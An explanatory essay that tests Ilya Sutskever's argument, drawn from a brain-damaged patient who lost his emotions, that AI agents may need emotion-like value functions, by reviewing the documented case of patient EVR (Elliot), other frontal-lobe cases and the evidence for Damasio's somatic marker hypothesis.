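# How much arguments about AI alignment should rely on single patients with brain damage

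## The argument from a man who lost his emotions

When people who build or study artificial intelligence cite patients with brain damage, their usual example is a man who kept his intelligence after damage to the front of his brain but lost his emotions, and with them his ability to run his own life. Some conclude that an artificial agent, a program that pursues goals over many steps, may also need something like emotion to act well. If they are right, designers would have to supply it as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

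Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, gave a widely discussed version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. They were comparing human learning with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Sutskever thought that a teenager knows much less than such a model but knows it more deeply, and he wondered whether evolution explains part of the difference. He then recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotional processing to "a stroke or an accident." The man felt no sadness or anger. He was still articulate, could solve little puzzles, and seemed fine on tests, but he became "extremely bad at making any decisions at all." He took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever asked what this case implies about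 the role of built-in emotions in making a person "a viable agent."

Sutskever did not name the man, but the description most closely matches a patient known as EVR. EVR's brain damage followed the removal of a tumor, not a stroke or an accident (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*).

### What Sutskever infers

Patel suggested that the man had lost "some almost value function-like thing", not just emotion, and Sutskever agreed that this was roughly the right analogy. "Value function" is a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it try things, scoring the results and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. In the simple version that Sutskever described, a model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution and gets a grade, and it learns nothing until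 then.

A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its present situation onward, so the agent can judge whether things are going well or badly without waiting for the end. In Sutskever's chess example, a player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and doesn't have to finish the game to learn from it. Likewise, a model that spends a thousand steps on one approach to a math problem and then judges it unpromising can learn right away not to start that way next time. On this view, the man at the sock drawer had no working signal that one pair was good enough, or that the choice hardly mattered.

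Sutskever concluded only that "maybe" the case suggests that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded, and that "maybe" people need this to be effective in the world. He first said that it "may or may not be possible" for a model to pick up the same thing from pre-training. When Patel pressed him, he said he thought it could, and that it was just "not 100% obvious." He also doubted that machine learning had a great analogy for emotions, since value functions didn't play a very prominent role in practice at the time. Later in the conversation, he granted that an agent can do without a value function, only more slowly.

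He also gave a reason for taking emotions seriously that does not depend on the patient. He argued that human emotions are fairly simple and mostly come from our mammal ancestors. Complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones are useful in a very broad range of situations, which may be why old emotions still help people in a world so different from the one they evolved in. He gave hunger as an exception, if it counts as an emotion, because it guides people badly where food is abundant.

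Others have relied more heavily on the same kind of patient. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), a paper on memory in language models, starts from people with this type of brain damage. It reports that a model's internal emotion signals are present when the model goes through an event and absent when it recalls the event, and it states without qualification that this is "precisely the deficit" the patients have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, took nearly the opposite lesson from Sutskever's story. He wrote that the man lost all his emotions "and in many ways things remained fine", which makes the case an example of how robust evolution's designs are. Both readings fit what Sutskever said, since the man passed his tests but could not pick his socks, and the story is too short to settle which fact matters more.

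### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The patient was as described. He lost his emotions, kept his intelligence and became bad at making decisions.
2. The loss of emotion caused the bad decisions.
3. What was true of him is true of people in general: human beings need emotion in order to decide well.
4. An artificial agent needs something that does the same job.

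Each step could be false even if the earlier ones are true. If a reader gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance of being true, provided that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If any step is false, the patient's case is not a good reason to build a value function into an agent. There may still be other good reasons to do so, and machines might still need something like emotion.

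The argument concerns patients with lesions, areas of damaged or removed brain tissue, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The region has no sharp borders. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023), a review of studies of such patients, counts several neighboring areas as one region because the existing studies hardly separate them. Researchers can't directly see whether a patient with such a lesion has lost his emotions, so they ask him, watch him and take bodily measurements. A common measurement is the skin conductance response, a brief change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweating causes this change, which researchers treat as a sign of bodily arousal.

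Studies of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) do not always show a general loss of feeling. In gambling experiments that Messimeris and colleagues review, such patients rated their winnings as pleasant and had normal bodily reactions to them. One study found that patients with vmPFC damage reported less happiness than people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, but a larger study of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries found no greater loss of pleasure in those with vmPFC damage on both sides. These findings can't establish what one particular man felt, but the claim that he felt no emotion needs its own evidence and probably does not describe most people with damage in the same place.

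The causal claim is harder to establish, and here lesions have an advantage over brain scans. A scan can show that a region is active while someone makes a choice, but the activity might merely accompany the choice. If people choose worse after losing the region, that is much better evidence that it contributes. The patient's good test results also make it unlikely that he decided badly because he had become less intelligent. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared, a dissociation.

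But surgery or a stroke destroys brain tissue that may do several jobs besides supporting emotion. Messimeris and colleagues list some of the proposals for what the vmPFC does. One is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, that emotional signals from the body steer choices. Another is that the vmPFC puts the values of very different things on a common scale, so that a person can compare them. A third is that it helps people learn a kind of map of how the situations they meet relate to one another. If the map theory is right, a patient might feel less and also choose badly, with neither problem causing the other. So the region could be necessary for good decisions even if emotion is not.

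A single-case study draws its conclusion from one patient, usually by comparing him with a group of healthy people, which limits what it can show about people in general. Doctors write up patients who are striking, and these may not be typical. Messimeris and colleagues found that people with vmPFC damage sometimes choose inconsistently, for example by picking A over B, B over C and then C over A. The effects are small where they appear at all, and these patients "can still make decisions readily." Over repeated choices their preferences vary more than other people's but mostly stay in a coherent order, perhaps because other brain areas make up for the damage. Spending hours at the sock drawer would be an extreme outcome for this kind of lesion. Group studies do reliably show that these patients are slow to change course when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. That is a real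 handicap for an agent, but a much narrower one than being unable to decide.

Someone can accept the rest of the argument and still reject the step from people to machines, as Mowshowitz roughly does. He accepts that a human being who relied on emotions for information, or to resolve uncertainty, will have "a big problem" without them, but he does not think an agent needs emotions if it is otherwise sufficiently aware of its situation. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the debate, supports his view with the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and has no emotional mechanism. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so although the example shows that some hard decisions do not require emotion, it does not show that a program could manage a person's savings without it.

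### Acting competently and acting morally

"Acting well" can mean acting competently or acting morally, and people use these patients to argue about both. An agent acts competently when it achieves its goals, such as finishing a job or keeping its money. It acts morally when it gives proper weight to other people's interests. Someone can have one quality without the other, like a successful swindler or a kind man who ruins himself. Sutskever's argument is about competence, as is clear from his words "viable" and "effective."

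The moral reading is as old as the other one. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that Damasio and his colleague Eslinger coined the phrase "acquired sociopathy" to describe how EVR's personality had changed. The much older case of Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman who survived an iron bar through the skull in 1848, supports both readings. Early reports quoted by Messimeris and colleagues describe a man who would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a river bed, which shows poor judgment of value. They also say he swore grossly and showed "but little deference for his fellows", which fits the moral reading.

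Writers who apply the moral version to AI tend to compare AI to sociopaths or psychopaths. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio now works, Margaret Crable suggests that AI agents are sociopathic "by their very nature" because they feel nothing, not even the fear for themselves that holds some human sociopaths back. Damasio proposes giving a machine something to lose. Its designers would pick internal variables to represent its "integrity" or "health", the machine would try to keep them in balance, and harmful actions would upset that balance. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a machine can only ever imitate empathy, as a psychopath does, and so lacks something ethics requires.

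Psychopaths differ from lesion patients such as EVR, who had learned the rules of social life and followed them for most of his years before the surgery. A language model is not much like either. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) discusses people with psychopathic traits, who can work out what others feel but respond weakly to their distress. This shows that in a biological system, understanding others' emotions does not depend on responding to them emotionally. The paper points out that this does not settle what a language model is doing, because a model has no emotional machinery to be blunted.

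Even within the human evidence, "less emotion, worse morals" is too simple. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes two findings about patients with vmPFC damage. In imaginary dilemmas, the patients were willing to push a man in front of a trolley to save several others, as one might expect if emotion no longer kept them from acting on the numbers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though someone guided only by calculation would have accepted the money. Some of the difference may be because the dilemmas were hypothetical and the money was real, but a simple lack of emotion cannot explain both results.

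Scheffer and colleagues tested the moral reading more directly. They gave 13 patients with vmPFC damage a series of choices between two decks of cards. For cards from one deck, the patients had to focus on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph, and for cards from the other, they had to describe the child's outward appearance. The researchers expected the patients to avoid the feeling deck. The patients chose it 47 percent of the time, against 44 percent for people with brain damage elsewhere and 37 percent for healthy people. In a second version, about imagining another person's reactions, the three groups' rates were nearly equal, at 33, 33 and 31 percent. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and picking a card in a laboratory requires no sacrifice. Other studies that Scheffer and colleagues cite found that these patients were worse at recognizing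 emotions in faces and voices, and less generous toward a partner whose misfortune they had just overheard. So the patients may well be bad at empathy but still willing to try it. Late in the interview, when he was no longer talking about the man with the socks, Sutskever made the related observation that even people with "emotional problems" tend to care how others see them.

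## What was recorded about patient EVR

EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant with a wife and children when doctors found a large tumor pressing on both of his frontal lobes from below. His personality had already begun to change. The tumor was a meningioma, a usually benign growth of the membranes around the brain. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had damaged, which left lesions in the vmPFC on both sides.

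Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described what happened next in a 1985 paper, which *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) summarizes in detail. EVR went back to work after three months. He soon quit to invest in a building partnership with a former coworker who had lost his own job, and the venture cost him his entire savings. Several employers then hired him and later fired him, mostly for being late and disorganized. His wife left him and he moved in with his parents. He remarried, divorced again, and then considered marrying a woman 14 years older. He was trying to persuade her to back a "luxury travel business" that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

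At home he refused to throw out dead houseplants, five broken television sets or bags of empty juice cans. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. Yet his manners and temper were normal, and he could talk sensibly about the economy and world events. Two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, all on scales where 100 is average. One evaluation concluded that he had no neurological problem and that psychotherapy could help him.

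### EVR and Elliot

Damasio retold the case for general readers in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he called the patient Elliot. Psychotherapy had failed by the time the two men met. Elliot was living with a sibling and could not get disability benefits because several professionals had declared his mind intact. They saw him as lazy at best and as faking an illness at worst. Damasio explained that brain damage had caused Elliot's failures, and Elliot got his benefits back.

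EVR and Elliot are the same man, though readers have to work this out by matching the two accounts, because Damasio gives his patients initials or pen names and leaves out identifying details. Both accounts describe a man who had a meningioma, went bankrupt with a dubious business partner, divorced twice, hoarded junk, and had an earlier evaluation that recommended psychotherapy. In both, he completed all six categories of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in exactly 70 sorts. The test requires patients to notice when the examiner changes the sorting rule, and many with frontal damage keep following the old one. For Elliot's later tests, Damasio cites a 1991 paper he wrote with Jeffrey Saver about a patient with "acquired sociopathy", a label also given to EVR.

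The accounts of EVR and Elliot differ in a few details. EVR lived with his parents and quit his job, while Elliot lived with a sibling and lost his job after ignoring repeated warnings. Damasio may have changed these details to protect the man's privacy, or the two accounts may describe different periods.

### The tests he passed

EVR passed even the few tests that are sensitive to frontal damage, the only ones Damasio had expected him to fail. Besides the card sorting, these included a test that asks for estimates nobody knows offhand, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. To answer, a person has to work out that giraffes live in zoos, guess how many zoos the city has and go on from there. EVR's profile on a standard personality questionnaire was also normal, which is more surprising because his family thought he had become a different person.

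Tests gave no sign that EVR had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. When Eslinger and Damasio asked him whether he would steal if he needed cash and was sure not to get caught, he answered much as the laboratory staff would have. Saver later gave him five tasks about social life. In one, he had to think of ways a character who had broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, he had to describe what a person would think after a bank teller handed them too much money, and what would happen next. He also had to describe, step by step, how a newcomer to a neighborhood might make friends, and to pick what would most likely happen after each of 30 cartoon scenes. He did at least as well as healthy people on these four tasks, and better than them on the bank teller task, which measured how readily he considered consequences.

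The fifth task was an interview about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The interviewer rates only the reasoning behind each answer, on a scale of five stages. EVR scored between the fourth and fifth stages. Damasio cites studies suggesting that only 11 percent of middle-class American men reach the fifth stage by age 36.

These results show that EVR still knew social rules, at least when someone asked him about them. They are weaker evidence of whether he could act on that knowledge, as Damasio pointed out. Most of the tasks required EVR to come up with options or predict events, not to choose what to do. His answers also had no effects, whereas in real life other people respond to what a person does, which changes the problem and calls for another decision. At the end of one session, after producing a long list of workable options, EVR smiled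 and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

### The record and the retelling

The first difference between Sutskever's story and this record is the cause of the damage, which he gave as a stroke or an accident. Either cause would fit many other patients. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) lists strokes, burst blood vessels and head injuries alongside tumors as common causes of vmPFC damage. Popular accounts also tend to discuss the patients as a group. Discover's *Thinking Faster*, for example, describes people whose lives fell apart after "a stroke or a tumor." Sutskever may have misremembered EVR's diagnosis, or he may have been thinking of someone else or a mixture of several people.

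It is harder to say how much emotion EVR had lost. Damasio at first saw nothing unusual because he was concentrating on EVR's intelligence. When he returned to the case after a break, he noticed that EVR described his own ruin like an uninvolved spectator. In many hours of conversation, Damasio saw no sadness, impatience or frustration in EVR, and felt that he himself suffered more from the stories than EVR did. EVR was just as calm in his daily life. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people for an experiment, he said that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer caused any reaction.

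EVR had a quiet sense of humor, and on rare occasions he lost his temper, though he was calm again within moments. Damasio's summary of the case describes emotion that was reduced but not absent. Sutskever described a man who felt no sadness or anger, which is close to what Damasio saw but somewhat more extreme. The evidence that EVR had changed came mainly from what he and his relatives remembered of the years before the tumor. Those memories are reasonable evidence of a large change but a poor way to tell very little emotion from none.

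The claim that he was bad at making "any decisions at all" is further from the record. EVR made plenty of decisions, many of them large and disastrous. He left a job, married against the advice of his family and friends, and handed his savings to a partner they had warned him about. But he struggled to decide small matters. If he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend a whole afternoon considering whether to arrange them by date, size or relevance. Or he might spend the whole day reading one of them, carefully and intelligently.

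An explanation of EVR's behavior has to cover both his slow decisions and his bad ones. Lacking a sense that further deliberation was pointless could explain the lost afternoon, but it doesn't obviously explain the building partnership, where more deliberation would have helped him. Slowness may also be less typical of such patients than bad judgment is. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, 2012) reports that patients with this damage chose less accurately between things they liked, but not more slowly.

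Neither Damasio's chapter on Elliot nor Loring and Meador's summary of the 1985 paper mentions socks. Loring and Meador do write that EVR could not buy small items without studying the brands, the prices and the best way to pay. The socks may therefore be invented or misremembered, but the behavior they illustrate is real.

### The man with the appointment book

The best-known story of indecision in *Descartes' Error* comes five chapters after Elliot's and is about a patient Damasio does not name. The man had vmPFC damage and had driven to the laboratory on icy winter roads. On the way he saw a woman ahead of him skid, hit the brakes and go into a ditch, and then he drove calmly across the same patch of ice. Damasio thought the man's lack of a normal emotional reaction had helped him, since most people would have had to stop themselves from braking in panic.

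The next day Damasio offered him two dates, a few days apart, for his next visit. For nearly half an hour the man listed reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and put his appointment book away.

The man with the appointment book could be Elliot, but Damasio doesn't say so. Some accounts merge the two. In one on the technology site Silicon Canals, the man has had surgery for a brain tumor, as Elliot had, and "arrives at no decision." In Damasio's version he accepts a date as soon as someone else picks it, which suggests that he had no strong objection to either date but could not stop comparing them. Time's *Glimpses of the Mind* correctly describes Elliot's tumor, his bad investments and his trouble with decisions. Specialists make mistakes too. Schneider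 and Koenigs write that EVR's "decades-long marriage" ended soon after his surgery, which is hardly possible because he was 35 when he had the operation.

These cases give some support to the opposite reading of Sutskever's story, that the man remained fine in many ways. EVR was still fine in conversation and on tests, and the man on the ice was better off than a frightened driver. But EVR's relatives had to house him, and they would not have agreed that things were fine.

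### Phineas Gage as a precedent

Retellings have changed a famous case before. Doctors were first astonished that Phineas Gage, the foreman with the iron bar, had survived. Henry Bigelow of Harvard examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind." Bigelow doubted that different parts of the brain have different jobs, and Gage seemed to prove him right. Loring and Meador cite a count of 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868. Eleven followed Bigelow, and none described a change in behavior. Then John Harlow, the doctor who had treated Gage, published a fuller report of how much he had changed, and Gage became the standard example of the view Bigelow had doubted.

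The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan went back to the original documents on Phineas Gage and found that later writers had added vices and failures that nobody who knew Gage had recorded. Gage drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which Macmillan took as a sign that he had recovered much of his ability to get along with people. Damasio, who presents EVR as "A Modern Phineas Gage", thinks Gage probably had an emotional defect too, but grants that the record is too thin to be certain.

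EVR's case is much better documented. Several teams examined him with standard tests while he was alive, and scans showed where the damage was. The misleading parts of his story come mostly from people who retold it without checking the facts.

### Why he decided badly, and how typical he was

One well-documented patient is enough to refute a general rule, and EVR refutes the rule that a person with a high IQ, a good memory and sound answers to moral questions must be able to run his own life. This conclusion doesn't depend on what he felt. His earlier career makes it unlikely that he had always been a reckless man who happened to test well.

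The case alone cannot explain why EVR failed. His emotions and his judgment changed together, and Damasio suspected that the emotional loss was partly to blame for the bad decisions. He also acknowledged that EVR might have a subtle fault in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which ordinary tests had missed. The damage also extended beyond the vmPFC. It was much more extensive on the right, where it had destroyed the white matter (the wiring that connects brain areas) in the core of the frontal lobe, so much of the right frontal cortex no longer worked. Any of this could have contributed, and researchers cannot vary one factor while holding the others fixed in a single patient.

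EVR was not chosen at random from people with frontal damage either. The doctors who referred him to Damasio were puzzled by him, and Damasio describes him as having "an especially pure version of the condition." By 1994 Damasio's group had studied 12 patients with similar damage and found flat emotion and poor decisions in all of them. Twelve patients are much better evidence than one, but patients often reach a specialist clinic because their lives have gone wrong. Patients in larger groups also resemble EVR less. A study that Schneider and Koenigs describe found blunted emotion among patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, but it also found irritability and a low tolerance for frustration, which EVR did not have.

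Accounts of another patient, K.M., can give different impressions depending on which part of his case they include. He fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes, and became violent and stubborn. Damasio cites him as a young man whose social behavior deteriorated after frontal damage, but leaves out what happened later, which Loring and Meador report. K.M. also developed severe epilepsy, and when he was 27 the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of his frontal lobes. His measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because he took a different form of the test. He became pleasant and considerate, served in the army and managed his money without much trouble. Donald Hebb, the psychologist who tested him, thought the diseased tissue had done more harm than its removal did. If that can happen, the amount of frontal tissue a patient has lost doesn't reliably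 predict how he will behave.

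## The somatic marker hypothesis, step by step

Damasio proposed that patients like EVR have lost an emotional signal that helps other people choose by marking options as good or bad. The signal is related to the body and learned from experience, and he called it a somatic marker, from the Greek word for "body". *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes how such signals might arise and the vmPFC's role in them. Damasio did not intend the hypothesis as a general theory of the frontal lobes.

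Damasio reached the hypothesis partly by elimination. The patients had lost much of their emotion and their good judgment together, and tests had found nothing wrong with their knowledge, intelligence, language, basic attention or basic working memory. Since no other impairment seemed able to explain their poor decisions, he reasoned that the loss of emotion must play an important part. He then inferred how a healthy brain would have to work for this kind of damage to have these effects.

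The argument depends on how good the tests were, because an impairment they missed could also explain the decisions. One such impairment might be trouble keeping imagined outcomes in mind. Damasio suggested that markers may help people do this, so losing the markers could cause the trouble. That possibility makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

Anatomy provided some independent support for the hypothesis. Studies of monkeys suggested that the vmPFC receives information from all the senses and is the only frontal region that sends signals to the centers controlling the internal organs. It is therefore well placed to connect a situation with a bodily reaction. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) point out in their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, that the anatomist Walle Nauta had drawn a very similar conclusion from the connections of the frontal lobes in 1971. Nauta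 thought that people choose between plans by comparing the feelings each evokes, and he wrote of "navigational markers".

### From an old experience to a new choice

Suppose a woman's neighbor asks to borrow her car for the weekend. Two years ago she lent it to her brother-in-law, who returned it with a dented door and denied causing the damage, and the family argued about it for months.

On Damasio's account, her brain recorded the facts of that episode in many places. Her vmPFC recorded only a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state that went with it, such as a tight stomach and a racing heart. The link lets the facts bring the feeling back. The brain doesn't need to store the bodily state itself, because it can produce that state again.

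When the neighbor asks, she recalls relevant facts and pictures what might happen. At almost the same moment, the link in her vmPFC activates brain regions that produce emotions, including the amygdala, which can trigger bodily reactions. The old bodily state can then return in either of two ways. In what Damasio called the "body loop", her stomach tightens, and the brain areas that sense the body register the change. In the "as if body loop", those areas become active as if her stomach had tightened, though it hasn't. Damasio believed that the body loop is older, in evolution and in each person's development, and that adults may use it less often than the "as if" loop.

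Either way, she now has a sense of her body while she pictures a particular outcome, perhaps the neighbor handing back the keys without mentioning a new scratch. This pairing marks the outcome as bad. If she notices the feeling, it works as a conscious alarm, just as a pleasant feeling would work as an incentive. If she doesn't notice it, it can still bias her choice, and she might start looking up bus times for her neighbor without knowing why. The feeling may have this effect by changing the release of dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to influence one another.

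She still has to think, but about fewer options. Say she could lend the car for the weekend, lend it for an afternoon, drive him herself, help pay for a rental or refuse, and each option could turn out in four ways. That makes 20 outcomes to compare. If the marker rules out both kinds of lending, 12 are left. Without markers, Damasio wrote, options and outcomes become "virtually equalized", so she would have to reason through all 20. This would take longer, and she might give the dented door too little weight even though she remembered it.

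The marker can be wrong. The neighbor may be a careful driver who has nothing in common with her brother-in-law. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), a reply to critics, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues grant that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions. They note that patients with vmPFC damage choose better than healthy people in certain tasks.

The mechanism would explain how EVR could pass so many tests. He could still recall facts but had lost the ability to bring back the bodily states that went with them. This loss should have little effect on sorting cards but a large effect on choosing a business partner. Damasio also used the mechanism to predict that patients would still have a bodily reaction to a sudden loud noise, but not to things whose emotional meaning depends on what they have learned. The noise triggers a reaction by a simpler route that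 bypasses the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

His group tested this by measuring skin conductance responses. Patients with vmPFC damage on both sides responded normally to loud noises and to taking a deep breath. But unlike healthy people and people with damage outside the frontal lobes, they did not respond to pictures of disasters and mutilated bodies. Linquist and Bartol point out in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers* that Damasio's 1996 summary omits part of the experiment. When the patients described the pictures aloud, they responded much as healthy people did. So they had not lost the connection between such scenes and bodily responses, though they may have needed words or closer attention to activate it.

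The experiment also involved no decisions. Damasio's group included only patients who had trouble with decisions in daily life, so it could not check whether people with the same damage who decided well still responded to the pictures. The results support the claim that these patients had unusual bodily reactions, but not the claim that those reactions were why they decided badly.

### Which version predicts what

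Damasio wrote that without markers, decisions become slow and error-prone, and that "random and impulsive" decisions are a related pattern. In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (2008), the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti says she thinks these descriptions belong to two different hypotheses. In her general version, markers are bodily preferences that people need in order to choose at all. In her long-term version, markers only signal an option's eventual consequences, so that a person does not simply take whatever is attractive now.

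The general version predicts indecision. Without her markers, the woman with the car would keep listing considerations while her neighbor waited. The long-term version predicts bad choices, which could be quick. She would hand over the keys at once because her neighbor would be grateful today and any quarrel would be weeks away.

Each version fits only part of what EVR did. The general version fits the hours he could spend comparing restaurants by their seating plans, menus, atmosphere and management, and the long-term version fits his investment in the building partnership.

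A defender could plausibly answer that one loss can have two effects. If all the options feel the same, a person may keep comparing them or may give up and pick one at random. But the hypothesis would then need to predict when each will happen. Otherwise, it fits a patient who takes too long, one who chooses badly and one who does both. Random picking also doesn't explain why a patient would keep choosing immediate rewards, because a person choosing randomly between two options would take the one that is better in the long run about half the time.

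Sutskever's story about the socks depends on the general version, which is the harder of the two to defend in its strongest form. Most people with vmPFC damage can still make decisions. Colombetti points out that even in the card game Damasio's group used as their main test, patients reliably preferred certain decks, though these were losing decks. If markers are necessary for any choice, these patients must still have some, so losing markers can't be what is wrong with them.

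Linquist and Bartol divide the hypothesis much further. They split deciding into five stages: noticing that there is something to decide, thinking of options, deliberating about them, evaluating them, and carrying out the choice. Deliberating includes finding relevant considerations and knowing when to stop, and evaluating includes giving options a value and ranking them. Markers could therefore do six jobs before the choice is carried out. In each job they could improve speed, accuracy or both, and in the final stage they could supply motivation, which makes 6 × 3 + 1 = 19 roles. Markers might be necessary for each role or merely helpful, so there are 38 versions of the hypothesis.

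Very different faults can look the same from the outside, and this matters more than the number. A man standing at his sock drawer may be unable to stop deliberating, unable to rank the socks, or unmotivated to put on the pair he has chosen.

Linquist and Bartol suspect that markers mainly help people notice that they have a decision to make or carry it out. EVR's good results on Saver's tasks suggest that he could still think of options, foresee consequences and plan relevant steps. In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described him as "not spontaneously motivated for action". When he woke up, he seemed to have no habit ready that would get him to wash, eat and go to work. Linquist and Bartol add that the published reports conflict about how readily he chose. According to the 1985 paper, he answered moral problems without hesitation, but the 1991 paper describes him as reluctant to choose and in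 need of prompting. Neither paper reports how long he took.

Their proposal explains EVR's lost mornings better than the loss of his savings. His relatives had warned him about the partnership, so he must have known he had a decision to make, and he certainly carried it out. He seems to have gone wrong in evaluating it, and tests in which he had nothing to gain or lose are weak evidence about that. Linquist and Bartol suggest that the damaged region may behave like a loose wire, sometimes failing to signal a decision and sometimes signaling one when none is needed. That could explain why he was both impulsive and indecisive, but the same idea could explain almost any pattern of behavior. They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from this one patient.

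### People whose bodies send fewer signals

If markers travel through the body, people whose brains receive less information from their bodies should make worse decisions. In the discussion accompanying Damasio's 1996 paper, the psychologist B. J. Everitt asked whether changing people's bodily reactions would change how they gambled. Damasio replied that in most circumstances the brain bypasses the body entirely, so such changes should have relatively little effect. He added that people with damaged spinal cords or peripheral nerves might show some effect and that the question needed more study.

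North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, compared 20 people with complete spinal cord injuries at the level of the sixth vertebra in the neck with 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Everyone played the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT), in which players take 100 cards from four decks and have to learn from experience that two of the decks lose money overall. North and O'Carroll expected the injured group to play more riskily, but found no significant difference in either the cards people chose or the money they ended up with. With groups of 20, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a large difference (0.9 standard deviations), so this one could easily have missed a modest effect.

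A second study looked at pure autonomic failure, a disease that usually begins in middle age or later. It destroys nerves that control automatic functions such as sweating and blood pressure, and patients no longer produce skin conductance responses. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) found that these patients were unimpaired on the IGT and normal at recognizing emotions in faces and working out what other people think. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions, a result that Heims and colleagues thought needed confirmation.

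Only six patients played the card game, and a sample that small can hide a moderate impairment. But according to Dunn and colleagues, the six did significantly better than the healthy comparison group, and the small sample is not a good explanation for that.

The evidence on the other side is weaker. Damasio's colleagues reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a form of nerve damage that reduces signals from the body, were mildly impaired on the IGT. When Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, these results had appeared only in conference abstracts, which contain too little detail to judge the methods.

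Another group studied people with epilepsy who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain. The patients played twice, once with the stimulator secretly switched on. As the game went on, they chose the winning decks more often with stimulation and less often without it. Their overall results did not differ between the two sessions because they chose better at the start without stimulation.

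Much older experiments on dogs had produced a similar puzzle. Researchers paralyzed the dogs with curare, a poison that stops the muscles from working, so the dogs got no feedback from moving. They still learned which signals warned of something unpleasant. Psychologists concluded that a state of the brain, not feedback from the body, was probably driving both the dogs' bodily reactions and their avoidance.

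### The "as if" reply

None of these people had lost every signal from the body. North and O'Carroll suggested that the vagus nerve, other nerves outside the spinal cord and hormones might matter as much as the spinal cord. People with pure autonomic failure can still feel their muscles and facial expressions. Colombetti notes that the two studies together rule out many possible sources of markers, since the patients had lost different signals. But one source could still replace another if it were lost.

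Defenders of the hypothesis can also appeal to the "as if" loop. The patients with autonomic failure had lived for decades with normal bodies before they became ill. Heims and colleagues suggest that by then they had developed ways of responding that no longer depended on the body, perhaps with the help of "as if" signals. On this view, people could need early bodily experience to learn to decide, even if adults can manage without it.

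Some evidence counts against this reply. A scanning study of 15 people with pure autonomic failure found less gray matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, two areas that help the brain represent the state of the body. Dunn and colleagues argue that the disease also weakens part of the "as if" loop, so the patients should have had at least some difficulty. But a smaller area can still work, and the scans could not show whether the patients were using it to make decisions.

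The larger concern is whether any result could count against the hypothesis. If people with reduced bodily signals choose badly, that seems to confirm it, but if they choose well, a defender can credit the remaining signals or the "as if" loop. Dunn and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to find or create a case in which all the bodily routes and the "as if" loop are disabled. Colombetti reaches the same conclusion about the general version, because its markers can include heart rate, hormones, muscle tension, blinking and the brain's representation of any of these.

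In 2004, Antoine Bechara, who developed the IGT in Damasio's laboratory, made the hypothesis more precise and easier to test. He proposed that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the "as if" loop when they are predictable. Outcomes in the IGT are uncertain, so the patients with autonomic failure should have needed the body loop and done badly. Their good results count against this version. The "as if" loop can't explain those results, so any defence of this version has to rely on the other bodily routes.

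The "as if" loop depends on the brain areas that sense the body, so damage to those areas should impair decisions even when the body is healthy. Another conference abstract from Damasio's colleagues reported impaired decisions in 12 patients with such damage on the right side of the brain, but not in 6 patients with damage on the left. The numbers are small, and these areas may do other things that the game requires, but the result could have gone against the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues also suggest scanning people with spinal injuries while they play. If these patients chose well without any activity in those areas, the "as if" loop could not explain their choices.

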